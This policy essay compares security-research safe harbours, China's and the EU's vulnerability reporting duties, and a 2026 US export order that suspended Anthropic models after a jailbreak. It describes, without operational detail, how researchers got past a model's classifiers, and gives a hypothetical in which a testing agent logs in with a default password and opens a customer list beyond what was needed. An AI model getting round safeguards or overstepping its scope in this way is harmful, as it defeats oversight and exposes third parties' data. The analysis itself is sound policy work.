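Belgium first adopted its safe harbour for security researchers in 2022 and rewrote it in a cybersecurity law of April 2024. Students and security firms both qualify, and they don't need the owner's permission in advance, except for certain sensitive systems such as those of the police and intelligence services. Researchers may do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw and report it, and they may publish only with the consent of the national cybersecurity centre, a government agency. The protection covers systems located in Belgium. The short reporting deadlines may be hard for hobbyists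 to meet, but the first notice can be brief.

Portugal added a protection for security researchers to its cybercrime law by a decree of December 2025. Researchers must not use certain methods, including denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops responding), phishing, password theft and malware. They also must not disrupt the service or alter data, and must delete what they obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed. The law also limits their economic gain, which could cause arguments about bug bounties because these reward a result rather than pay a wage.

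A German case shows what can happen without such a law. A freelance programmer examining a client's software found a password that opened a database containing the personal data of several hundred thousand online shoppers, and he reported the problem. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined him €3,000 for unauthorised access, and a higher court upheld the verdict that November. The same month, the justice ministry circulated a draft law under which access would not count as unauthorised if the researcher meant to find a flaw and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office, and did no more than necessary. The governing coalition collapsed within days and the draft lapsed. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for security research.

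In May 2022 the US Justice Department, without new legislation, told federal prosecutors to decline cases under the main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, when the evidence shows good-faith security research. The researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve security. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money from the owner does not qualify. A defendant cannot enforce the policy in court, and the department can withdraw it without Congress. State prosecutors can still bring charges under state law, and companies can still sue under the federal statute.

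Such a policy would also fit poorly with the UN convention, which the United States has not signed. Under Article 21, members should try to use prosecutors' discretion to make law enforcement as effective as possible and to deter offences. A statutory defence avoids this problem because the same article leaves defences to national law.

### Britain's narrow proposal

Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no general defence for research in the public interest. In a Home Office call for evidence, two-thirds of respondents said the Act did not sufficiently protect legitimate security work, though people with a grievance are the most likely to respond. In December 2025, Security Minister Dan Jarvis promised a statutory defence, and in May 2026 the government announced it would amend the Act.

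According to sources who had heard the details, cited in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the proposed defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real, although system owners routinely want proof before they act. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people, or 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce, held that accreditation. Those who qualified would have to carry out each test personally, which would rule out the usual arrangement of a senior tester supervising juniors or automated tools.

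The government worried that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry representatives answered that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported trouble prosecuting criminals. This argument is fair for Belgium, where the conditions exclude anyone who intends harm or fails to report what they find, but weaker for Germany, given the Jülich conviction.

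One British researcher told the police about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. A senior officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Insurers and employers can't rely on that assurance, and industry bodies say that some British firms already send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. This lets the firms continue their defensive work, but it costs more and isn't an option for people without an office abroad.

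On 9 December 2026 the government repeated its promise in its National Cyber Action Plan. Martin notes in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan does not specify who would qualify for the defence or under what safeguards, so the final version could be wider than the one sources described in May. The government intends to put the defence in a National Security Bill, which KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) describes as still unpublished. The 1990 rules apply until Parliament passes the bill.

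### Testing AI, and testing with AI

None of the five countries' texts explicitly addresses autonomous agents. The Belgian and Portuguese laws protect a person who looks for a flaw, and their conditions do not forbid using software to do so. An agent could still break a condition that its operator meant to respect, for example by guessing passwords, which the Portuguese conditions forbid. The British requirement to test personally would seem to exclude agents, but The Record reports that the government had not addressed the question.

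These protections may not cover some research on AI systems themselves. Breaking into the server that runs a model is ordinary hacking, and the same protections apply as for any other server. But a jailbreak, which gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, may involve only typing an unusual request into an account the researcher pays for. If the result is biased or dangerous text, it is doubtful that the researcher has found a "security flaw" as the American policy uses the term. The company may also suspend the account, even if prosecutors have promised not to bring charges.

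Researchers therefore asked for an exemption from American copyright law to study bias and harmful output in generative AI, and the Justice Department's computer-crime lawyers supported protection for such work. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, and the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice. An exemption for security research already exists, but it requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's owner.

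In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused the exemption. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was valuable but found that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts and limits on use, came mainly from the companies' terms of service, which an exemption would not have changed. The Office also doubted that common techniques, such as writing prompts to get round a model's safeguards, bypassed a technical lock. This makes the refusal less damaging, since a researcher does not need an exemption for something the statute does not forbid. But the Office's reasoning is not a court judgment, and the next round of exemptions is not due until October 2027.

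Some companies have since made their own promises. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, published standard terms under which a company agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to sue over it. The terms bind only the companies that adopt them.

US state legislatures have so far focused on AI developers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of them. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". The bill places no duty on researchers, but it would give developers a reason to refuse requests that look like the start of an attack. This could affect defenders, because their requests to confirm a flaw look much like an attacker's.

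### An agent in the wrong country

A security researcher in Leeds has a contract to test a client's network and gives an AI agent a list of the client's internet addresses. One entry is out of date, and the address now belongs to a small shop in Ghent with no connection to the researcher or the client. At eight in the evening the agent finds an administrator's login page there, tries a default password and gets in. It opens the customer list to confirm what the account can do, and records a serious vulnerability. The researcher reads the log at nine the next morning and stops the agent.

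Under Belgian law, hacking is a crime only if the intruder knows they have no right to enter. The researcher thought the server was the client's, so it is doubtful that they committed the offence. If a prosecutor disagreed, the researcher could still use the safe harbour as a foreigner, because the server is in Belgium. The researcher did not intend to defraud or harm anyone. The customer list is a problem because logging in had already shown that the password worked, so the agent arguably did more than necessary. The deadline for the first notice depends on when the flaw was discovered, and the law does not settle whether that was when the agent noted it or when a human read the log. The first reading puts the deadline at eight that evening and the second at nine the following morning, so the prudent course is to notify the shop and the Belgian centre before eight that evening.

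British law applies as well, because the researcher was in Britain. The basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act also requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised, so the same honest mistake is a good answer to a charge over the first login. That answer would be much weaker if the researcher had seen the shop's name in the log and let the agent carry on. If the agent had crashed the server, a different offence could apply, which requires knowledge that the act is unauthorised and at least recklessness about impairing a computer.

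The two laws diverge if the researcher, now knowing whose server it is, logs in again to check that the report is accurate. Belgium may excuse this as necessary verification. In Britain it is knowing, unauthorised access, and the Belgian safe harbour is no defence in a British court. The proposed British defence, as sources described it in May, would not help either, because it covers scanning but not logging in.

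Both treaties allow for this overlap. A state must be able to prosecute offences committed on its territory, and under the UN convention it may also claim jurisdiction when the victim is one of its nationals. When several states pursue the same conduct, they are to consult one another where appropriate, but neither treaty obliges a state to honour another's safe harbour. Belgian law protects the researcher only if they notify the Belgian centre. That notice is a signed account of the intrusion, and a British prosecutor might one day ask to see it.

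## China's and the EU's rules on who is told of a software flaw first

Belgium's safe harbour protects researchers who report their findings to a government agency. China and the EU also require software makers to report flaws to the state. Since September 2021, companies that supply products in China have had to tell the industry ministry about a flaw within two days of learning of it, whether or not a patch exists. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required a first report within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already using the flaw. The state therefore learns of far more unpatched flaws under China's rule than under the EU's, and AI agents that find flaws in bulk will widen the gap.

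### What China's 2021 regulation requires

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued the regulation in July 2021. According to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), suppliers of hardware or software must verify a suspected flaw immediately, repair it promptly and file it on MIIT's platform within two days. The filing includes the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics and likely harm, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. A supplier that refuses to comply can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000.

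It is less clear whether someone who finds a flaw in another company's product must also tell the state. Duan and Xie say the regulation only encourages this. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, think it is compulsory in practice, because in December 2021 Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for not reporting a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library. The question matters less when the supplier does business in China, since the supplier must then report to the state whatever the finder sends it.

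Researchers may not publish a flaw before the supplier has dealt with it, unless the supplier first agrees and the two ministries assess the case. When they publish, they must include a remedy. During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish. They also may not publish or provide tools made "specifically" to endanger networks. Cary and Del Rosso read this as a ban on releasing proofs of concept, though a researcher could argue that a file that only crashes a test machine has another purpose.

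China's regulation also forbids researchers to share details of unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the product's supplier. Unlike the Wassenaar exemption, it does not let them share those details with foreign emergency response teams.

### Where the reports go

Cary and Del Rosso used regulations, membership lists and the databases' websites to trace where the reports go. MIIT's database doesn't publish the reports it receives. It passes them to a police ministry centre and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team, which runs its own database. That second database supplies information to organisations that are meant to use it in security products. These include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso link to the hack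 of the US insurer Anthem.

The MSS also collects flaws through its own separate database. The database's 151 partner companies must employ a minimum number of researchers and submit a minimum number of flaws to keep their status. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that these requirements total at least 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. These are contractual minimums, so the real totals could be higher, or lower if the MSS doesn't enforce them. Of the 103 companies they identified as members of MIIT's databases, 48 also contribute to the MSS database.

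### Whether the reports feed attacks

The intelligence service thus has a route to the reports, but it is harder to show that it uses them for attacks. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by a commission that advises the US Congress, says flatly that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. The best statistical evidence predates the regulation. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future analysed publication dates in the MSS database and concluded that the service had probably delayed publishing severe flaws so that its hackers could use them. The company later found that someone had altered the dates.

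Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese security firm, suggest a similar practice at the police ministry. According to Insurance Journal (2025), i-Soon employees discussed asking the ministry for zero-days (flaws unknown to the supplier) found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Flaws from the contest may therefore have reached the police and their contractors, but this reveals little about what happens to the reports that suppliers must file.

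Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* made the most direct claim about the regulation itself. As Cary and Del Rosso summarise it, the report found that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days and called the regulation a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The same groups could also have found or bought more flaws on their own.

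CNCERT/CC's database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power stations, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suggest that CNCERT/CC was holding flaws back until patches were available. They also suspect that MIIT wasn't telling the suppliers, since patches would otherwise have appeared and publication would have resumed. Researchers may instead have stopped sending their findings to a voluntary database once a compulsory one existed.

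One foreign supplier had a similar experience. It reported flaws in its own products to MIIT, received no reports from other researchers in return, and saw a significant drop in reports from China. Cary and Del Rosso do not name the company. The regulation was not the only thing discouraging such reports. Before it existed, Chinese and American policies had already deprived foreign suppliers of some free security work. China had stopped its researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests in 2017, and American trade restrictions had reduced reports from the Chinese firms they targeted.

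### China's reasons

In its 2021 explanation of the regulation, MIIT says the rules protect national network security and make clear who must repair a flaw. It argues that news of a flaw spreads quickly through websites, the press and conferences, and can harm many users if no remedy exists. It also complains that some private platforms for collecting flaws were badly run and published them without permission. Western vendors make much the same case for private reporting and time to patch, but that case doesn't explain why the state needs a copy of the report within two days.

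Cary and Del Rosso offer a better defensive reason. Security companies that can see every filing can write rules that detect an attack before the supplier has a patch. American security companies usually learn of a flaw only when it receives a public number or when someone attacks a customer. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that Chinese companies have this access. MIIT does run a team that helps mobile app makers fix flaws, which would improve security whatever the intelligence services do with the reports.

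### The EU's narrower trigger

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of them apply from December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report any "actively exploited" vulnerability they become aware of, meaning one that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in someone's system without permission. According to TechTarget, this excludes ordinary bugs and flaws that the manufacturer patches before anyone exploits them. A defender's own proof of concept doesn't count either, because the defender is not malicious. Manufacturers must separately report severe security incidents.

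The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The fuller notice describes the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and any protective steps, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A final report follows within 14 days after a fix is available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that open-source stewards, organisations that support free software, have the same duty to the extent that they help develop a product.

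Each report goes through one online platform to a national incident response team, normally in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions, and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team must pass it without delay to its counterparts in every member state where the product is on sale, so a report about a popular program could reach all 27.

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), the first team can hold a report back from the others only if the danger of sharing it outweighs the benefit even with strict handling rules. The team also needs a specific ground, such as the manufacturer expecting a fix within 72 hours or the report containing enough detail for someone to build an exploit. It may also withhold a report from a particular national team that hackers have compromised or that cannot keep secrets.

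ENISA normally receives all the information at once. A manufacturer can ask for ENISA to receive only an outline if attackers have used the flaw in just one country, if sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or if it would create an imminent and serious risk. cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's New Guidance Confirms the Disclosure Delay Is for Vulnerabilities Only* (2026), an independent guide, stresses that the national team decides on the request and that the deadlines keep running.

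### A store of unpatched flaws

In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Katie Moussouris, who had helped to renegotiate the Wassenaar text, warned that if other countries copied China, they would gather "an unprecedented treasure trove of unpatched bugs" for adversaries to steal. The EU's platform holds a smaller collection, but attackers have already exploited every flaw in it, so a thief would not need to guess which ones were worth using.

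Supporters of the EU duty can answer that at least one attacker already knows about each reported flaw, so keeping quiet mostly hurts the people under attack. The notices must give general information but need not include a working exploit. ENISA must also restrict information about unpatched flaws to people who need to know, and must report any breach of the platform. These are reasonable protections against theft, but they do less to stop a government from using what it receives, because the reporting articles do not expressly forbid a national response team from sharing a notice with its own country's intelligence service.

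### One flaw under both rules

Suppose a company in Munich sells a photo editor in China and the EU. On Monday at nine, a researcher in Shanghai uses an AI agent to find a flaw in the program and e-mails the company, which confirms the flaw within the hour.

| When | Under the Chinese regulation | Under the EU Act |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the researcher writes to the company | Allowed, because the company supplies the product; the regulation also encourages a report to the state | No duty to report to an authority |
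| Wednesday: two days have passed | The company must have filed the flaw with MIIT | Still no duty |
| Thursday noon: the company gets reliable evidence that an intruder has used the flaw | MIIT already has the report | Early warning due by Friday noon and the fuller notice by Sunday noon, to the German response team and ENISA |
| The following Wednesday: the company releases a patch | The researcher may publish the flaw with its remedy, but no attack tools | Final report due within 14 days |

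Without Thursday's intrusion, the company would not have had to tell the European authorities anything, while MIIT would have known about the unpatched flaw for a week. Cary and Del Rosso say the duty to report to MIIT covers firms that do business in China, so the company could not avoid it by keeping its security team in Munich. A flaw in the German version would usually be in the Chinese version too.

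### When an agent finds two thousand

Agents can greatly increase the number of flaws a company finds at once. For example, the Munich company might run an agent on all its products and confirm 2,000 flaws in a week, slightly more than the yearly minimum that Cary and Del Rosso calculated for the MSS's 151 partners. MIIT would have all the reports within days. If the company's engineers could repair 50 flaws a week, half would still be open after 20 weeks, and the last patch would appear after 40. The agent could also draft the patches, but people would still have to test them, and customers would have to install them.

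Cary and Del Rosso argued in 2023 that the United States would gain little by copying China's reporting duty, partly because companies took nine days on average to patch a reported flaw in 2018–2019. A government could do little for defenders in that time. A 40-week queue weakens the argument because early warning would help defenders for months, but spies and thieves would also have months to use the same list.

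The European authorities would receive reports only of the flaws that attackers exploited. If attackers exploited 40 of the 2,000 before the company repaired them, the company would have to file up to 120 separate notices. Staff would have to enter these through the website, because the platform launched without a way for companies' software to file them. Attackers who use agents could therefore overload the system just when national teams most need to know which flaws are urgent.

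The two duties also give the company different incentives to look for flaws. A company can avoid having to report a flaw under the Act by finding and repairing it early. Under the Chinese regulation, the state learns of each flaw the company finds, so a company that distrusts MIIT has a reason to run the agent only as fast as its engineers can patch, and someone else's agent could find the remaining flaws.

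## The US order that shut off two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the strongest AI models, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June. The finding that prompted the order seems to have been minor, though officials had reason to worry about what the underlying model could do. The order made no exception for defensive work, although how fast a company can find its own flaws depends on which AI models it may use. Defenders outside the United States waited longest to get Mythos 5 back.

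### From release to recall

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. The US government and Britain's AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before the release on 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

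Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around those safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). According to a company source, the government told Anthropic at one o'clock on Friday that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe. Officials say they had already spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

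On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

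Lutnick attached conditions, according to the letter reported in Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the two models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly promised to give the government early access to its most capable future models and to provide staff and computing power to help test them.

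### Why access counted as an export

Under the US deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Releasing it to a Brazilian engineer working in Virginia on a temporary visa therefore counts as an export to Brazil. The rule does not treat US permanent residents as foreign.

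The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation and privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to China. Because it did not publish this one, lawyers at first had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggested a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. A later analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two other powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

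The second power is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign military intelligence might want these models, but says nobody had used this power before to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

It is also doubtful that using a hosted model is an export, even if some of its answers might be. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits a model's parameters best, but Anthropic's customers never receive those. To bar foreigners from the model altogether, the department had to treat access as an export. Three published opinions from its own Bureau of Industry and Security, issued between 2009 and 2014, suggest that it is not. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

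The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking account holders would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build a model into their internal tools, so a foreign employee may use it without logging in to Anthropic's service.

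Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the government wanted this result. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, that export control was the available legal tool but the "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from the whole market before they sent a letter about foreigners, which supports his view.

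### How serious the bypass was

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. In his account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model, and the administration acted "reluctantly". Other officials complained that Anthropic had released Fable knowing a jailbreak was possible. They mostly criticised the company's attitude and said little about what the bypass produced.

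Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the same jailbreak. This claim is more alarming, but there is even less evidence for it. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

On 12 June Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the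 exploit could reproduce it.

Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar exemptions, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what they found. Her view carries weight because of her experience, though Anthropic chose to show her the report.

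The evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon demonstrated, but it doesn't settle what else the technique might have unlocked. Officials feared that people could reach the full abilities of a model that, by Anthropic's own description, finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other. Anthropic replied that testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but it also thought somebody would probably find one eventually. A government could reasonably refuse to take that risk. But the risk was the same on 9 June, when, according to a source close to Anthropic, the government did not object to the release. Anthropic itself says it had explicit approval.

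### The open letter and other critics

On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, sent Lutnick and the National Cyber Director an open letter asking them to lift the order. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported 54 signatories on the morning of 15 June, and *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (Ortutay, 2026) reported more than 100 by that afternoon. The signatories included the head of the security company Sophos and people from Adobe and Nvidia.

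The signatories conceded that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but said they were "not uniquely good". They also thought it dangerous to take the best tools from defenders when Chinese models were only months behind. These two arguments are in tension, because if other models are about as good, defenders could have switched to them and lost little, and if Fable and Mythos are the best, attackers would want them too. The letter is more convincing on procedure, where the signatories asked for "an open, scientific and transparent process" for judging such risks. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by a group that helped to draft the letter, accepts that states may regulate AI companies but objects to how the US did so here.

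Some critics took the danger more seriously than the signatories did. William Wright, who runs Closed Door Security and did not sign, said the government's reaction suggested that worries about jailbreaking were real, but he thought a sudden ban would cause chaos for any critical industries that had started using the models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren, who used to work on military cyber strategy, welcomes the administration's new concern about AI and hacking. He argues that the United States has a short time to fix its software before China has equally strong models, and should use that time to get such models to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too.

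William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, is more pessimistic in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He calls unregulated access to AI dangerous and doubts that any technical fix for jailbreaks will last. Strict controls also have a poor record, because foreign buyers of night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption turned to other suppliers or developed their own. He sees no clearly better option than to keep innovating faster than China.

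### What defenders lost

Most defenders probably lost little in the short term. Fable 5 had been public for three days, Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Fable's classifiers already sent many security questions to a weaker model, a practice users had complained about. Defenders could lose more in the longer run. Mozilla's engineers, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that the order did not cover, to find 271 vulnerabilities that they then fixed in a single version of Firefox.

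Anthropic's foreign employees were more directly affected. They remained barred from Mythos 5 for two weeks, and many needed the new models for their work. Rozenshtein warned that controls of this kind could shut out some of the researchers who would have to repair the safeguards.

Allied organisations also fared worse than American ones. Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations, many of which run or defend critical infrastructure. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the remaining partners in Project Glasswing, including all those abroad. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off. This is plausible, but he is not reported to have named any.

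Parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA) also lost access to Mythos 5 in June. The Nextgov article *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) connected that loss with a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the export order may have had nothing to do with it.

The new classifier is a more lasting problem. Anthropic admits that the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A maintainer who asks Fable to check an image parser for mistakes is now more likely to get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. Nobody has identified a flaw that went unfixed because of the classifier or the shutdown, though such cases would be hard to spot.

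The order also made foreign governments warier of American models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told G7 leaders that it showed the danger of relying on US models, and French politicians compared it to having the electricity cut off. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis cautions against reading the order as a weapon aimed at Europe, since nothing suggests that allies were the target. European users, such as a hospital in Lyon, would still have lost access whatever the target was.

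### Voluntary testing and the charge of licensing

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It created a clearinghouse where companies and the government can share software vulnerabilities. It also directed a group led by the NSA to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Participation was to be voluntary, and the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to an analysis in Just Security, the president could not have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress.

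After the shutdown, an administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration first. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, although it had planned an open launch. It said the government had asked for the limited release and knew who the partners were. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light for a broad release.

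*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. Many others take a similar view, including the free-market R Street Institute, whose *The Fable Fiasco* calls the June directive the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed.

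The executive order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, and OpenAI described its own twelve-day delay as a short-term step while the government worked out a regular process. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a developer that has watched a rival's main product disappear within nine hours of a phone call is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. In practice this is close to a licensing system, except that applicants for a licence can normally read the rules, and the administration did not publish the framework it finished in early August.

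Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out a grudge. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the June order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the order by saying it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. His response shows hostility, but not that hostility caused the order.

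According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework excludes open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Attackers can download these regardless of what the US government decides about Fable.

### What notice, criteria and an appeal would have changed

A few days' notice would probably have prevented most of the disruption. Anthropic could have redirected Fable's security questions to a weaker model while it trained the new classifier, and left the rest of the service running. But if a hostile group was using the jailbreak, notice would have given it more time. A rule could deal with this by allowing an immediate suspension for a short fixed period if the government gives the developer its evidence in writing. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence in June.

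Amodei and the officials disagreed about whether a narrow bypass mattered, so notice would not have ended the argument. Published criteria could have specified whether a jailbreak counts when weaker models can do the same thing. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could use a provisional category of its control list to publish technical thresholds that would apply to every developer.

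Such criteria might well have been stricter on Anthropic. A threshold based on capability would probably have covered Mythos 5 before its release, and perhaps Fable 5. Amodei had called for something similar two days before the order, in an essay proposing mandatory testing by a qualified third party. But customers would at least have known whether they could rely on the model before they built products on it.

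Legion LegalTech, an American company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June. It argued that no export classification covers models hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that the government lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case. No court therefore ruled in that case on whether remote access is an export, and the department can use the same theory that it is again. An appeal against an order that lasts 18 days would be useful only if a judge or panel could see secret evidence and decide within the week.

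These reforms would mainly protect developers. Defenders would have gained more if Lutnick had included the exemption of 26 June in the first letter, on 12 June. He could also have extended it to the foreign defenders whom Anthropic had already admitted to Project Glasswing. The Wassenaar list lets people share technical knowledge with whoever will fix a flaw, but the June order had no equivalent. When the government did make exceptions, it published no test for who counted as trusted.

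## Measuring how much danger a model adds

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government could not agree whether one jailbreak justified shutting off two models, partly because there was no accepted scale for judging its severity. Restricting dangerous models or exempting harmless findings requires measuring how much each model or finding adds to the tools attackers already have. The usual measures do this badly, because an automated judge may count a refusal as a successful attack, and a model may get credit for work done by the software around it. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, and the EU's AI Act gives regulators power over the most capable models, but neither the scale nor the Act yet settles who should do the measuring.

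### Why a rule needs a baseline

If a free scanner already reports a faulty multiplication in an image parser, a model that also finds it adds little danger, and keeping that model from the public protects almost nobody. If only the new model can turn the flaw into a working exploit, who can use the model matters a good deal. A threshold such as "models that can find vulnerabilities" would cover both cases, along with almost any model that can program.

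Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, has already published a framework under which it tests its models for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards when a model crosses a set threshold. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that these thresholds are hard to set and evaluate for hacking.

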